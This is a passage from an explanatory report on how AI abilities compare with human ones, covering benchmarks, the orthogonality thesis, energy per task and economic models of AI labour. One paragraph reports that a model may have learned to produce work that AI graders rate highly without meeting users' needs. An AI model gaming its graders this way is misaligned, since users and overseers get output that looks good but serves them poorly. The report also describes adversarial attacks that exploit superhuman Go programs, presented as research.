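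The theorem also applies to people. Averaged over all possible problems, a chess champion does no better than someone who guesses at random. Anyone who used the theorem to deny that machines could be smarter than people would also have to deny that people are smarter than a program that guesses at random.

### Why the Legg–Hutter measure permits weak spots

Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter proposed a measure of intelligence in 2007 that avoids this problem by giving more weight to simpler tasks. Genewein and colleagues use it as the inspiration for their account of superintelligence. In the standard formula, the intelligence of an agent π is

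Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) · V(π, μ)

The sum covers every computable environment μ, which includes a world that responds to the agent's actions and a rule for rewarding them. V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect in that environment, scaled from 0 to 1. K(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes the environment, and each extra bit halves the environment's weight in the sum.

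The result is a weighted average, so it too can hide a serious weakness. An environment that takes 20 bits to describe has a weight of about one in a million, so an agent that failed there completely would lose at most a millionth of a point. Carrying a tray through a crowded restaurant would take a far longer program to describe, so its weight would be almost negligible. In principle, an agent could score higher than a person and still be worse at waiting tables in any restaurant.

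Genewein and colleagues accept that real systems' abilities may be jagged compared with human ones, even if the overall measure rises smoothly. They suggest one could limit the measure to tasks of current or future human interest. This would bring it closer to what most people mean by intelligence, though it would still be an average.

AIXI is a theoretical agent that achieves the highest possible Legg–Hutter score, though no computer could run it exactly. Genewein and colleagues note that a more specialised algorithm may beat even AIXI on a particular set of tests. AIXI is certain to do better only if the set is broad enough.

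## Where AI is ahead of people and where it is behind

No overall score shows which of a machine's abilities are ahead of people's and which are behind. By late 2026 the strongest models could solve research-level mathematics problems, yet they still sometimes miscounted objects in a photograph. The term "jagged frontier" for this unevenness comes from a 2023 field experiment by Dell'Acqua and colleagues, in which management consultants who used AI did better at some realistic tasks and worse at others that looked similar.

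### Mathematics, persuasion and hacking

FrontierMath is Epoch AI's collection of difficult mathematics problems, and Tier 4 is its hardest part. Mathematicians wrote the problems so that a computer can check the answers. When Epoch launched Tier 4 in July 2025, the best model solved about 5% of its 50 problems. In June 2026 Epoch corrected errors across the collection and republished the tier with 43 problems. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on the new set in September and then solved the one remaining problem that no AI had solved before, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026). Epoch declared the tier saturated, meaning it can no longer distinguish between the best models.

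There is no human score to compare with this result. A specialist could probably solve the problems in their own field, given enough time, but very few mathematicians could work across all the fields. Astra is therefore well ahead of a typical mathematician in breadth, but its lead over the best specialist in each field is harder to judge.

Open problems are a different kind of test, because nobody knows the answers in advance. The mathematician Paul Erdős left hundreds of them. In *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini* (January 2026), Feng and colleagues ran a system based on Google's Gemini on 700 Erdős problems that a public database listed as open. They resolved 13, but eight of these already had published solutions that the database had missed. Several generations of models have come out since then.

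*AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg et al., 2026), a preprint from the UK's AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford, compared AI systems with debate champions and professional canvassers. The AI systems were more persuasive than the champions and nearly three times as effective as the canvassers at raising donations of real money. Persuasion is only one part of social skill, so an AI that persuades well might still be worse than a good manager at calming an upset colleague.

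AISI also spent five months building a simulated company network as a hacking test, and predicted that no model released in 2026 would break into it. GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI released on 17 November, broke in on all 12 attempts. Its fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. This shows great ability, but without results for human hackers on the same network, we can't tell how large the model's lead over people is, if it has any.

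### Easy questions that models get wrong

In November 2026 Google DeepMind released *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), which tested 18 models on 544 prompts that most people find easy. One task is to look at a picture of coffee mugs and count those in front that have no steam rising from them. Another is to name the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign.

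The prompts come in 136 families, each with one original question and three variations that change the wording, objects or layout but need the same skill. To pass a family, a model must answer all four prompts correctly on all four attempts, for a total of 16 correct answers. The five best models got 96% to 98% of individual answers right but passed only 85.8% of families on average. GPT-6.2 Astra did best, with 97.8% of individual answers and 92.4% of families. The weakest of the 18 models passed 18.6% of families.

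If Astra's errors fell at random across the prompts, it would get 16 answers in a row right only about 70% of the time, since 0.978 to the 16th power is 0.70. It passed far more than 70% of the families, so its errors must be concentrated in a few of them, roughly ten out of 136. Astra seems to have a few specific weaknesses and to be very reliable elsewhere.

About 73% of all wrong answers came from errors of visual perception. Mistakes about positions, directions or paths made up 31% of the wrong answers, and miscounted objects another 23%, according to *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions* (Faisal, 2026). Letting the models reason for longer helped much less with images than with text.

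The exam doesn't measure how often models fail at easy tasks in general, because it includes an original question only if at least one of five models got it wrong at least once in four tries during May and June 2026. Models would presumably score much higher on a random sample of questions that people find easy.

### How people do on the same exam

Google DeepMind did test people, but only on part of the exam. Faisal reports that four human raters answered each original question once, and that at least three of the four answers were correct for every question in the final set. The raters averaged 90.8%.

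The best models did better than the raters on single answers, though the comparison is rough because the models' figure also includes the variations. The selection of questions also favoured people, since a question stayed in the exam only if most raters could answer it and some model couldn't. The raters' 90.8% and the models' 85.8% don't show that people are more reliable, because only the models had to get 16 answers right. A person who had to do that would probably make occasional mistakes from boredom alone.

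The exam suggests that people are ahead on some questions. Most raters could answer every original question, whereas Astra's errors are concentrated in a few families of questions. Average scores don't show this pattern, but it matters for whether AI surpasses people at everything.

The comparison with people is clearer for clock reading. On ClockBench, a test released in September 2025 that uses pictures of clocks with hands, people scored about 89% and the best model about 13%. Stanford's *AI Index Report 2026* put the best model at about 50%. Developers have released much stronger models since then, so the best of them probably score above 50%. But the mistakes in Humanity's First Exam suggest that models are still weak at judging positions and directions in a picture.

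AI systems from different companies seem to share these weaknesses. *Using Profiles of Cognitive Capability to Assess AI Suitability for Workplace Tasks* (Prunty, Tešić and colleagues, 2026) profiled six AI systems on abilities such as memory, planning and spatial understanding. Performance varied more between abilities than between model families. An employer whose model is bad at a task may therefore gain little by switching to another company's.

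### Long tasks and learning on the job

A new employee learns over weeks which colleague to ask and which mistakes to avoid. A language model's parameters normally stay fixed while it works, so it can keep what it learns only in its context or in saved notes. GPT-5 scored zero for long-term memory storage in 2025, as described earlier. There is little direct evidence on how well current models learn over weeks. *Cognitive Dark Matter* (Mineault, Griffiths and Escola, 2026) places lifelong learning among the abilities that AI research has rarely explored.

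An analysis of long software tasks gives some indirect evidence. For each model, it compares the task length at which the model succeeds 80% of the time (t80) with the length at which it succeeds half the time (t50). A task's length is the time it takes a skilled person. If a model were equally likely to make a fatal error in every minute of work, t80/t50 would be about 0.3. Early models were close to that, models since GPT-4 have a ratio of about 0.2, and people have a ratio of about 0.04. A lower ratio means that success falls more slowly as tasks get longer.

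To see what this implies, suppose the chance of completing a task of length t is

S(t) = 2^(−(t/t50)^k)

where k is chosen to fit the ratio. At t = t50 the chance is 50% for everyone. For a task ten times as long, it would be 0.1% with a constant risk of error, about 3% for recent models and about 21% for people. Anthropic's Mythos had a t50 of about 16 hours in spring 2026, so a task ten times as long would take a person four working weeks.

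This goes far beyond any task researchers have measured, and the human ratio may exaggerate how well people hold up on long tasks. A group of people includes experts who keep succeeding at lengths where beginners fail, so the group's success rate falls slowly even if no individual is especially good at recovering from mistakes. Mineault and colleagues also found that the models' ratio has barely changed since GPT-4, although t50 has grown 240-fold. Models can now do much longer tasks because they make fewer errors per step, but they don't seem to have become much better at recovering from them.

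### A program that fails the easiest puzzle

A small experiment shows how a program can excel at hard problems and fail at easy ones. Bhatia (2026), in *How a Simple Puzzle Reveals the Jagged Edge of AI's Abilities*, trained a language model on the 15 puzzle, in which a player slides numbered tiles around a four-by-four grid to put them in order. The training data contained no human language, only a million examples that Bhatia generated by running a standard solving program on random boards. Each example listed the starting board in 16 symbols, then the moves that solve it, then an end symbol. The model learned to predict the next symbol.

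The trained model solved all but two of 3,000 new random boards. It couldn't have memorised them, because the puzzle has more than ten trillion arrangements. Bhatia then gave it a board that was one move from being solved. The model made a few wrong moves and then tried to move a tile that was stuck. It failed in much the same way on a board that was already solved. It had assigned its first wrong moves a probability of more than 97%.

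The cause was the training data. Only about one random board in three million is within 20 moves of being solved, so a million examples would probably include none. Every solution passes through a nearly solved position just before it ends, but by then the model is continuing a long list of moves. It had never seen an example that started with a nearly solved board and needed only one move. A person who can solve a difficult board can also solve an easy one, since solving the difficult board means reaching an easy one along the way. The model had learned something that works for almost every board, but it had not learned to solve the easy ones.

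Adding easy boards to the training data would probably fix this. But Bhatia's model was tiny, and its task had a short, exact description, which made the missing cases easy to identify. A general-purpose model is used for far more kinds of tasks, and its developers can't list every case missing from its training data.

### Why the profile is uneven

Mineault and colleagues similarly argue that large models progress quickly where training data and tests are plentiful and slowly where they are scarce. The internet contains an enormous amount of finished writing and code, but much less about how the people who produced it noticed a mistake or decided to try another approach. The researchers call the mental processes missing from such data "cognitive dark matter", and include among them common sense, mental flexibility and the ability to monitor one's own thinking.

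In one example, they asked leading models from late 2025 to write a web application for practising three chess endgames. The models wrote hundreds of lines of code for a board with movable pieces but often filled it with impossible positions, even though the application already included a chess library that could have checked them. A beginner might have struggled with the code but would have checked whether the application worked. The authors expected newer models to avoid this failure. Their broader explanation is plausible but hard to test, because the abilities with the least training data are also the ones that researchers have measured least.

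Another cause is that computers can check some kinds of work automatically. A program can compare an answer in mathematics with the correct one, or run a piece of code to see whether it works, so during post-training a model can practise on millions of problems without a person marking them. A program can't check in the same way whether a reply was tactful or whether a report gave the client what they wanted. Developers can ask another model to grade such work, but the model in training may then learn to produce work that gets high grades without meeting the client's needs.

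Something like this may have happened with GPT-6.2 Astra. In *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, the blogger thezvi describes a model that solves extremely hard problems but often misjudges what the user wants, and that seems very good at producing what an AI grader will rate highly. At Every, a company of about 30 people that tries new models on its own work, nobody who tested Astra switched back to it. Other users praised the model, especially for mathematics and science. These are anecdotes from people with different tastes, but the pattern would be expected if training rewards mainly improved the work that computers can check.

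Models can also lose visual details before they start reasoning about an image. Many divide the image into small square patches and turn each patch into a list of numbers, which the language model then uses roughly as it uses words. Developers have often trained this first stage, called the image encoder, by matching images to captions. A caption such as "a neon sign above a bar" is correct whatever the colour of the third letter, so this training does little to make the encoder record that colour. *Eyes Wide Shut?* (Tong et al., 2024) found pairs of images that people could easily tell apart but that a widely used encoder represented almost identically. The models it tested often answered simple questions about these pairs wrongly. Later reasoning cannot recover a detail that the encoder has lost. This may be why extra reasoning helped so little with the images in Humanity's First Exam,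 though developers publish too little about their newest models to be sure.

### How quickly one gap closed

AI models score far below people on ARC-AGI-3, a set of simple computer games that come without instructions. Players have to work out the rules and the goal by trying things. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, tested about 500 members of the public and reports that people can solve every game. In March 2026 the best model scored about 0.5%. Two newer models did no better. GPT-5.5 scored 0.43% and Claude Opus 4.7 scored 0.18%, according to ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*.

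By September GPT-6 Astra had scored 62.7% on the standard version of the test. The result depends heavily on the harness, the software that connects a model to the games. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* explains that the standard harness lets a model carry forward only the notes it writes, while the "provider adapter" also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between moves and condenses long sessions. With the adapter, Astra's best score was 99.9%. Much of its shortfall on the standard version therefore came from difficulty keeping track of what it had already worked out, rather than from an inability to learn the games.

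| Model | Date in 2026 | Standard harness | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best model at launch | March | about 0.5% | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | September | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | November | 54.9% | 98.2% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November | 70.3% | 100% |

The November figures come from ARC Prize results that thezvi quotes. People disagree about which column is fairer. Chollet, the creator of the ARC puzzles, rejects software built for the benchmark but accepts general settings available to every customer, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*.

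Astra also learned efficiently. With the adapter, it used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many per level on average. The baseline is the median number of actions among people who finished the level, so it leaves out those who gave up. ARC Prize had expected people to remain more efficient even after machines could solve the games. ARC Prize doesn't claim that Astra is an AGI, because the games have fixed rules and clear goals, unlike most of life.

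The gap has closed only for the strongest models. ARC Prize's *Results* lists Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at 99.09% and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 at 97.72%. Inkling 2 Small, which Thinking Machines released in the same month, scored only 2.55%, but it scored 81.7% on the older ARC-AGI-2 puzzles. So a model can do well on one kind of abstract puzzle and fail almost completely on another.

### Weak spots in superhuman Go programs

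Programs have been far better than the best human players at the board game Go since 2017, but they still have weaknesses that an amateur could exploit. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2023), Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained a program to beat KataGo, one of the strongest Go programs, by playing against it many times. The attacking program won more than 97% of its games against KataGo running at superhuman strength, although it played ordinary Go badly enough to lose to amateurs.

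Its main trick was to get KataGo to form a large ring of stones and then to surround the ring. KataGo didn't detect the danger until it was too late to save the stones, though most competent players would have seen the attack coming. Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur and one of the researchers, learned the trick and won 14 of 15 games against KataGo without a computer's help during play.

Later attempts at repair had only limited success. Tseng and colleagues tested three defences in *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024). KataGo's developers had already added positions from the attack to its training, but a newly trained attacker beat the updated program 91% of the time. The researchers then trained a defender and an attacker in turn for several rounds, and a fresh attacker still won 81% of its games against the final defender. They also built a Go program with a different kind of neural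 network, in case the original design was to blame, but an attacker beat it 78% of the time. The defences did protect against attacks the researchers already knew about, but new attackers found other weaknesses.

These weaknesses almost never matter in normal play. An attacker has to search for them, often with a great deal of computing power, and KataGo would still beat any professional who played ordinary Go. People also have weaknesses that others can exploit, as magicians do. But Go is a narrow task with exact rules, unlimited practice games and an automatic check on who won. If developers can't remove every serious weakness there, they will probably find it harder in a general-purpose system.

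### Temporary gaps or a changing supply of them

The gaps may be temporary. Scores on ARC-AGI-3 rose from almost zero to more than 60% in six months on the same harness. Clock reading improved sharply within a year, and Google's *We’re launching Humanity’s First Exam and a Kaggle hackathon* reports significant progress on the exam's easy questions over the previous six months. Once researchers have described a weakness and built a test for it, developers can usually collect the right data or change the training. Predictions that a particular failure will last have often been wrong.

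On the other reading, new gaps keep appearing as old ones close. Humanity's First Exam identified 321 questions that leading models got wrong in spring 2026. Alongside the exam, Google launched a three-week competition for everyday questions that current models get wrong. The Go results suggest that such searches may keep finding failures long after a program has become superhuman on average.

In *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence*, Gans (2026) imagines an AI model that has the correct answers at certain points along a line of tasks and has to estimate the answers in between. Its estimates are worst in the middle of long gaps. A user is more likely to land in a long gap than a short one because long gaps cover more tasks. If half the gaps are 2 units long and half are 8, the average gap is 5 units, but the gap a user lands in averages 6.8. Doubling the number of known points halves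 every gap but leaves their relative sizes the same, so the model improves but remains just as uneven.

Relative unevenness doesn't necessarily keep a machine behind people, however. In Gans's main version of the model, known points fall at random with density λ, and the share of tasks that lie in a gap longer than some length c is

(1 + λc) · e^(−λc)

Suppose people do better than the machine wherever a gap is longer than c. If the average gap is c, people are ahead on 74% of tasks. Doubling the density of known points reduces this to 41%, a second doubling to 9%, and a third to 0.3%. The share never reaches zero, and 0.3% of a million tasks is still 3,000.

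The model assumes that new points are equally likely to land anywhere on the line. Gaps in tact or spatial judgement will shrink more slowly than the formula implies if data about them remain scarce while data about mathematics pile up. An attacker who looks for the longest gap will also find one far more often than an ordinary user would. Current evidence fits a combination of the two readings, since well-known weaknesses tend to disappear within a year or so but a careful search still finds others. Researchers could more easily tell whether the supply of weaknesses is running out if they repeated the same search, with the same effort, on each new generation of AI models and counted what they found.

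## Advantages that grow with computing power, and traits that intelligence does not bring

Most of the gaps described so far concern what a model has or hasn't learned. Other differences come from running on a computer instead of a brain, and would remain even if a model knew exactly what a person knows. Genewein and colleagues list six such advantages, all of which grow as computers become more powerful.

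### Six advantages of running on a computer

The most obvious advantage is the speed of input and output. An average reader needs several hours for a book, while a language model can take in several books in seconds, and more chips let it take in more at once. Neil Lawrence, whose argument Genewein and colleagues discuss, sees some benefit in the human limit, because people who can tell each other only a little at a time have to form compact models of the world and of one another. A machine that can transmit everything may never need to form them, although training on human writing does seem to give language models some of these abstractions.

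Computers can also speed up thinking. Faster chips run the same chain of reasoning in less time, and additional chips can follow many lines of reasoning at once. Adding chips helps less when each step depends on the one before, so the gain from each extra chip will probably shrink. People cannot replace their brains with faster ones. A program could also pause for a century during a long space voyage and then resume, which a person cannot do.

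Memory is a third advantage. People can keep only a few unrelated items in mind at once, whereas a model's context can hold whole books, and larger memory chips let it hold more. Models have also memorised large parts of the internet. They are still weak at learning lastingly from their work, and more memory doesn't by itself fix that.

A human mind depends on one brain and dies with it, but an operator can move an AI system to a newer or more efficient computer, perhaps while the system is running, or spread its parts over several machines. Better hardware therefore improves existing AI systems as well as new ones.

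Operators can copy an AI system exactly, so they don't have to train each expert separately. A surgeon takes more than a decade to train, and the next surgeon has to start from the beginning. Operators can copy an AI system's skills and its memory of past work, keep a backup, and start or stop copies as demand changes. With more computing power, they can run more copies at once.

Finally, copies of an AI system can share experience. People pass on what they have learned through speech and writing, which leave most of it out. AI systems can store and replay one another's complete records, and identical copies can also average the changes that training makes to their parameters. Genewein and colleagues caution that records of someone else's decisions may not be enough to learn from. Suppose a log shows that patients who received a certain drug died more often. If the doctor gave the drug only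 to the sickest patients, and the log doesn't record that reason, a system that learned from the log could wrongly conclude that the drug was harmful.

How fast these advantages grow depends on the price of computing. Genewein and colleagues estimate that better chips and more efficient programs cut the cost of running the same AI workload to a quarter or less each year. If that continued, a job that costs $1 billion today would cost about $15,000 in eight years. They warn that the trend could slow and that more capable models might need much more computing. Even so, human brains are not becoming more efficient at any comparable rate.

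### Limits that apply to any mind

More computing power helps more with some problems than with others. For some problems, the best known exact method takes twice as long with each added item. If a machine worked a million times faster than a person, it could handle only about 20 more items in the same time, because 20 doublings multiply the work by about a million. Such limits often describe only the worst case, and a good approximate answer may be much easier to find. Other problems have no general solution. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can work out, for every possible program, whether that program will ever stop.

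Chaos limits prediction in a similar way. Small errors in measuring the weather grow until they overwhelm the forecast. If errors double every two days, measurements a thousand times more precise extend the forecast by only about 20 days.

Experiments also take time. A medical trial that follows patients for five years can't be finished sooner unless someone can simulate the human body well enough to replace the trial. Suppose scientists need ten years to design a drug and five to test it. A machine that designed the drug in an afternoon would cut the total from fifteen years to about five, making the whole process only about three times as fast.

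All these limits apply to people too, so at most they produce a tie, which is consistent with dominance. But they can greatly reduce the advantage of being more intelligent. Genewein and colleagues add that we can rarely work out from such limits whether a particular achievement, such as a cure for ageing, is possible.

### Goals and character

A machine may not become kinder or more honest as it becomes smarter. In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) proposed the orthogonality thesis, which holds that almost any level of intelligence could in principle be combined with almost any final goal. A final goal is something an agent pursues for its own sake. Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and finding means to an end. One of his examples is an AI whose only goal is to count the grains of sand on the Philippine island of Boracay.

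The main argument is that the same planning skill can serve any goal. A chess program that searches for winning moves could, with a small change to its scoring, search just as well for losing ones. Bostrom allows some exceptions. A very simple mind couldn't hold a complicated goal, and a mind that wanted to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long. The thesis concerns what is possible, so it doesn't predict which goals real systems will have.

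*Orthogonality Analysis and Metaethics* points to highly intelligent people whose intelligence seems to have had little effect on their ethics. A few such cases are weak evidence about people in general and even weaker evidence about machines.

Some moral realists, who think there are objective moral truths, expect a superintelligence to discover those truths and act on them. Olle Häggström examines this view in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* (2021). The view requires that objective moral truths exist, that any sufficiently intelligent agent can learn them, and that any such agent must act on them once it does. Philosophers dispute all three claims. The last is perhaps the hardest to accept, since people often do things they believe to be wrong.

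Bostrom answers that understanding moral truths might take more than intelligence as he defines it. He borrows the philosopher Derek Parfit's example of a man who cares about his own pain on every day except future Tuesdays. The man would choose agony next Tuesday over the mildest ache on Wednesday. Parfit considered this irrational, but the man could still be excellent at planning. This defence depends on a narrow definition of intelligence. If intelligence included moral understanding, a superintelligence would understand morality by definition, but we still wouldn't know whether it cared about morality.

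*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) objects that intelligence and values are not separate in nature. Perception, learning and reasoning evolved because they helped organisms survive, so what an organism learns depends on what it needs. The paper therefore calls stories about a superintelligence that turns the Earth into paperclips highly unrealistic. Evolution may explain why human intelligence comes with values, but it doesn't show that an AI system would share human values, since developers train AI for other purposes.

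Circumstances may also favour some goals over others. *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis* (2020) distinguishes a strong version of the thesis, which applies in every environment, from a weak one, which requires only that each combination of intelligence and goal be possible in some environment. Its counterexamples affect only the strong version. Bostrom also describes how an agent whose goals others can inspect may benefit from adopting the goal of keeping its promises, because others will then trust it enough to make deals.

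Even the weak version undermines the inference from intelligence to good character. Developers might train a machine to be more patient than any nurse, but they would have to aim for patience specifically. For some traits it isn't clear what "better" means, such as a willingness to take risks, which is more useful in a test pilot than in an anaesthetist.

### Whether intelligence brings consciousness

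Consciousness, the capacity to have experiences such as pain, may be another attribute that intelligence does not bring. Functionalists think a mind depends on how its parts work together, not on what they are made of. In 1995 the philosopher David Chalmers defended a view of this kind with a thought experiment in which surgeons replace a person's neurons one at a time with chips that send identical signals. The person's behaviour never changes, and Chalmers found it implausible that their experience could fade without their noticing.

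The philosopher John Searle objected that a simulation is not the thing it simulates, since a computer model of a rainstorm doesn't get anyone wet. The physicist Roger Penrose has suggested that consciousness may depend on physical processes that no computer can reproduce.

Even if Chalmers is right, intelligence might not be enough for consciousness. His argument concerns a machine that copies the brain's organisation in detail, while a language model may reach the same answers in a very different way. There is no agreed test for whether such a model is conscious. A model's statement that it has feelings is poor evidence, because the model learned from a great deal of writing in which people describe their own feelings.

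If intelligence doesn't bring consciousness, people may keep an attribute that a machine would not gain however capable it became. The machine then wouldn't surpass people in every attribute, if consciousness is counted as one, but it could still outperform them at every task.

### Energy per task

Energy use is easier to compare. A human brain runs on about 20 watts, so it uses about 20 watt-hours (Wh) in an hour. The first two rows of the table come from *TokWatt* (Bahi, 2026), which collected 134 published estimates of the energy AI uses per task and adjusted them to cover the whole server and the data centre's cooling. The last two rows cover longer tasks and come from *The real energy use of agentic AI* (The Climate Brink), in which the climate scientist Zeke Hausfather analysed eight weeks of his own work with a coding agent.

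| Task | Energy | Range | Time in which a brain uses as much |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short chat answer | 0.34 Wh | 0.16–0.99 Wh | 1 minute |
| Answer after extended reasoning | 4.7 Wh | 1.1–34 Wh | 14 minutes |
| One request to a coding agent | 150 Wh | 60–290 Wh | 7.5 hours |
| Typical session with a coding agent | 600 Wh | 250–1,200 Wh | 30 hours |

The AI uses less energy than a person's brain if the person would need longer than the time in the last column. Most people would take more than a minute to write even a short answer, so AI usually uses less energy on simple questions. An agent uses less energy than a brain on a request that saves two days of work, but much more on one that saves an hour.

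Agents need so much energy because one request can lead to many runs of the model. Hausfather's 1,138 requests led to more than 14,000 runs, and about 96% of the text processed was earlier material the agent was rereading. Chips can also consume power while they wait. Digital Trends' *AI's energy tax was already concerning* describes a study in which agents used an average of 348 Wh per request and chips were idle for up to 54.5% of the time while agents waited for other software.

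These figures are uncertain. Hausfather had to estimate the energy per unit of text, because Anthropic does not publish it. Bahi also gives 150 Wh for an agent's task, but four of the six agent estimates in the database come from Hausfather, so this is not independent confirmation. Researchers have directly measured the energy use of models they can run themselves. *Where Do the Joules Go?* (2026) found that solving a problem took 25 times as much energy per answer as conversation, because the answers were longer and each fragment of text took more energy. A problem-solving answer took 4,625 joules on average, or about 1.3 Wh, which a brain uses in four minutes.

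Energy use per word also favours AI. At 20 watts and 200 spoken words a minute, a brain uses 6 joules per word. *More than MACs* (2025) found that language models on current chips use less. That measurement covers only the chips, which, according to Bahi, account for 58% of the energy Google reports for a typical request. For longer work, a blog post called *LLMs are as energy efficient as brains* estimates that a person's brain uses 135 Wh on a task that takes 404 minutes, while an agent uses 50 to 500 Wh.

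A brain also needs a body, which raises the human figure to around 100 watts. On that basis, one request to Hausfather's agent uses as much energy as a person does in an hour and a half. This comparison leaves out the energy used to train the model and to raise and educate the person. People therefore have an energy advantage on some tasks, but not in general. That advantage will probably shrink for any fixed task, since the energy efficiency of leading AI chips doubles about every two years.

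### Services people want from a person

AI cannot be human, and some customers care about that. Chess programs have been far stronger than any grandmaster for years, but people still watch grandmasters play.

Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, doubts that this preference would protect many jobs. He imagines an AI therapist that is as good as a team of the world's best therapists, knows the patient perfectly and is always available. He also asks whether parents would deny a sick child better medical care because it lacked "the human touch". In his model, enough computing power can make up for the missing human touch, though the amount needed may be so large that people keep the work.

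Restrepo's examples are most convincing when the customer wants a result, such as recovery from an illness, and less convincing when the customer wants a person to be involved. Even a good wedding speech would lose most of its point if a machine gave it instead of a friend. Restrepo accepts that humans may continue to provide hospitality and live performance.

People may also keep work because someone has to check what AI has done. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) describes them as verifiers of last resort, whose experience of the physical world helps them catch costly mistakes. According to the paper, this advantage is precarious because AI also improves the tools for measuring and checking work.

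### Why dominance would not by itself end human work

Even a machine that was better at every paid task would not necessarily leave people without work. Suppose that in an hour an AI system can produce 100 reports or 10 meals, while a person can produce 1 report or 5 meals. The AI is better at both, but it gives up 10 reports for each meal it makes, while the person gives up only a fifth of a report. Because the person gives up less, they have a comparative advantage in making meals.

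Suppose there are ten AI-hours and ten person-hours, and people want 50 meals. If the AI makes all the meals, it has five hours left to write 500 reports, and the people can write ten more. If the people make the meals, the AI can write 1,000 reports. The second arrangement produces the same number of meals and 490 more reports. Both sides gain from trading at any price between a fifth of a report and ten reports per meal.

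This result depends on AI-hours being scarce. If anyone can buy as many as they like for $1 each, a meal from the AI costs $0.10, and nobody will pay more than that for the same meal from a person. Someone who makes five meals an hour then earns at most $0.50 an hour. In general, an employer would pay no more for someone's work than it would cost to have AI do it. The person still has a comparative advantage in meals, but that doesn't guarantee a living wage.

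The ceiling would also fall with the price of AI. If that price dropped fourfold a year, the person's hour would be worth less than one cent after three years. Other things would become cheaper too, so the wage should be judged by what it can buy. At the original prices, $0.50 buys either the five meals the person could have cooked in that hour or 50 reports, though the person could have written only one. On these assumptions the person is no worse off than without AI, as long as ingredients, rent and everything else the AI doesn't make have not become more expensive.

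### How economists model unlimited AI

Restrepo reaches a similar result for a whole economy. His model assumes that AI can do every kind of work given enough computing power, and that the supply of computing power keeps growing. In the long run, the wage for work that both people and AI do is

wage = A · α

Here α is the computing power needed to do an hour of the person's work, and A is the value of what one more unit of computing power could produce elsewhere. In the meals example, α is half an AI-hour and A is $1. Wages stay above zero because a person's work frees computing power for other uses. They eventually stop falling because Restrepo assumes α settles at a minimum above zero.

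He also explains why people and AI would not simply specialise, as they do in the example with ten AI-hours. If AI wrote all the reports and people cooked all the meals, growth in AI would produce ever more reports but no more meals. Eventually another meal would be worth so many reports that it would make sense to have AI cook too. Restrepo therefore expects AI to take on all "bottleneck" work, the work that must expand for the economy to keep growing. People could still do some of it alongside AI. They might also keep some "supplementary" work to themselves, such as crafts or hospitality, but it would pay less than it would cost to have AI do it.

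In this model, total wages would be no lower than before AI, because workers could always set up a separate economy without AI and produce what they did before. Individual workers could still lose a great deal if AI suddenly learned their rare skill. This result also depends on the assumption that computing power and labour are the only scarce resources. If workers needed land or energy that the AI economy was also buying, they might no longer be able to afford their old way of life. Restrepo thinks the possible loss is limited, partly because AI could help expand the supply of land and energy.

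Labour's share of total income would still approach zero as computing power grew, though perhaps not soon. Restrepo cites estimates that matching the work of one brain takes 10^15 to 10^18 calculations per second, so matching eight billion would take at least 8 × 10^24. He estimates that all the world's computers can do 10^21. On these figures, computing power would have to grow at least 8,000-fold just to match all human brains.

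Other economic models change one or more of Restrepo's assumptions. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) allows physical work to need far more computing power than mental work. People could then keep essential physical jobs, and a share of total income, for a long time. In *The Economic Benefits and Costs of AI* (2026), all workers whom AI can replace move into producing AI once it is productive enough. *Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium* (2026) focuses on how easily firms can replace workers with AI, measured by the elasticity of substitution. If this elasticity is below 1, more AI raises both wages and labour's share of income. Between 1 and about 3, wages rise but labour's share falls, and above about 3 wages fall too. The meals example is the extreme case, in which an AI's meal is a perfect substitute for a person's.

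In *Organizing Intelligence*, Imas, Koh and Legg (2026) model AI that outperforms people on every ability they include. Their example has six coders, six writers and two coordinators, and firms can run any number of copies of an AI at a fixed price. Each coder scores 9 for coding and 1 for writing, and each writer has the reverse scores. The coordinators are weak at both but help others work together. When the AI surpasses everyone at coding, writing and coordination, the coders and writers keep their jobs in a small market, while the coordinators lose theirs. Firms still hire the coders and writers because these workers accept wages low enough to compete with the price of AI. Imas and colleagues stress that this holds only near the threshold of superintelligence, and they don't model further improvements in the AI.

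The result also depends on what people can get without a job. In the main example, the lowest wage they will accept is a quarter of the price of running one copy of the AI. In another version, that wage equals the full price, and the AI scores only 4 for both coding and writing, which makes it less than half as good as the human coders and writers at their own specialities. As the AI gets better at coordination, firms made up entirely of AI still become cheaper than human ones, and all twelve coders and writers lose their jobs at once.

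## How one trained model becomes many workers

The examples of trade between people and AI assume that AI-hours are scarce. Their scarcity depends on how many copies of a model the world's chips can run. A developer that has just trained a model usually has enough chips to run hundreds of thousands of copies, because training a model takes far more computation than running one copy.

### How many copies the training chips can run

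A developer pays for training once, but running the model costs something each time, because every answer needs new computation.

Language models read and write text in tokens, fragments that average about three quarters of an English word. To generate one token, a model with N parameters performs roughly one multiplication and one addition per parameter, or 2N operations. Training on one token takes about 6N operations, because working out how each parameter should change adds about 4N. Training on D tokens therefore takes about 6ND operations. For models that use only some of their parameters for each token, N counts only those parameters.

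A cluster of chips that finishes this work in T seconds performs 6ND/T operations a second. A copy that generates v tokens a second needs 2Nv operations a second, so the cluster can run

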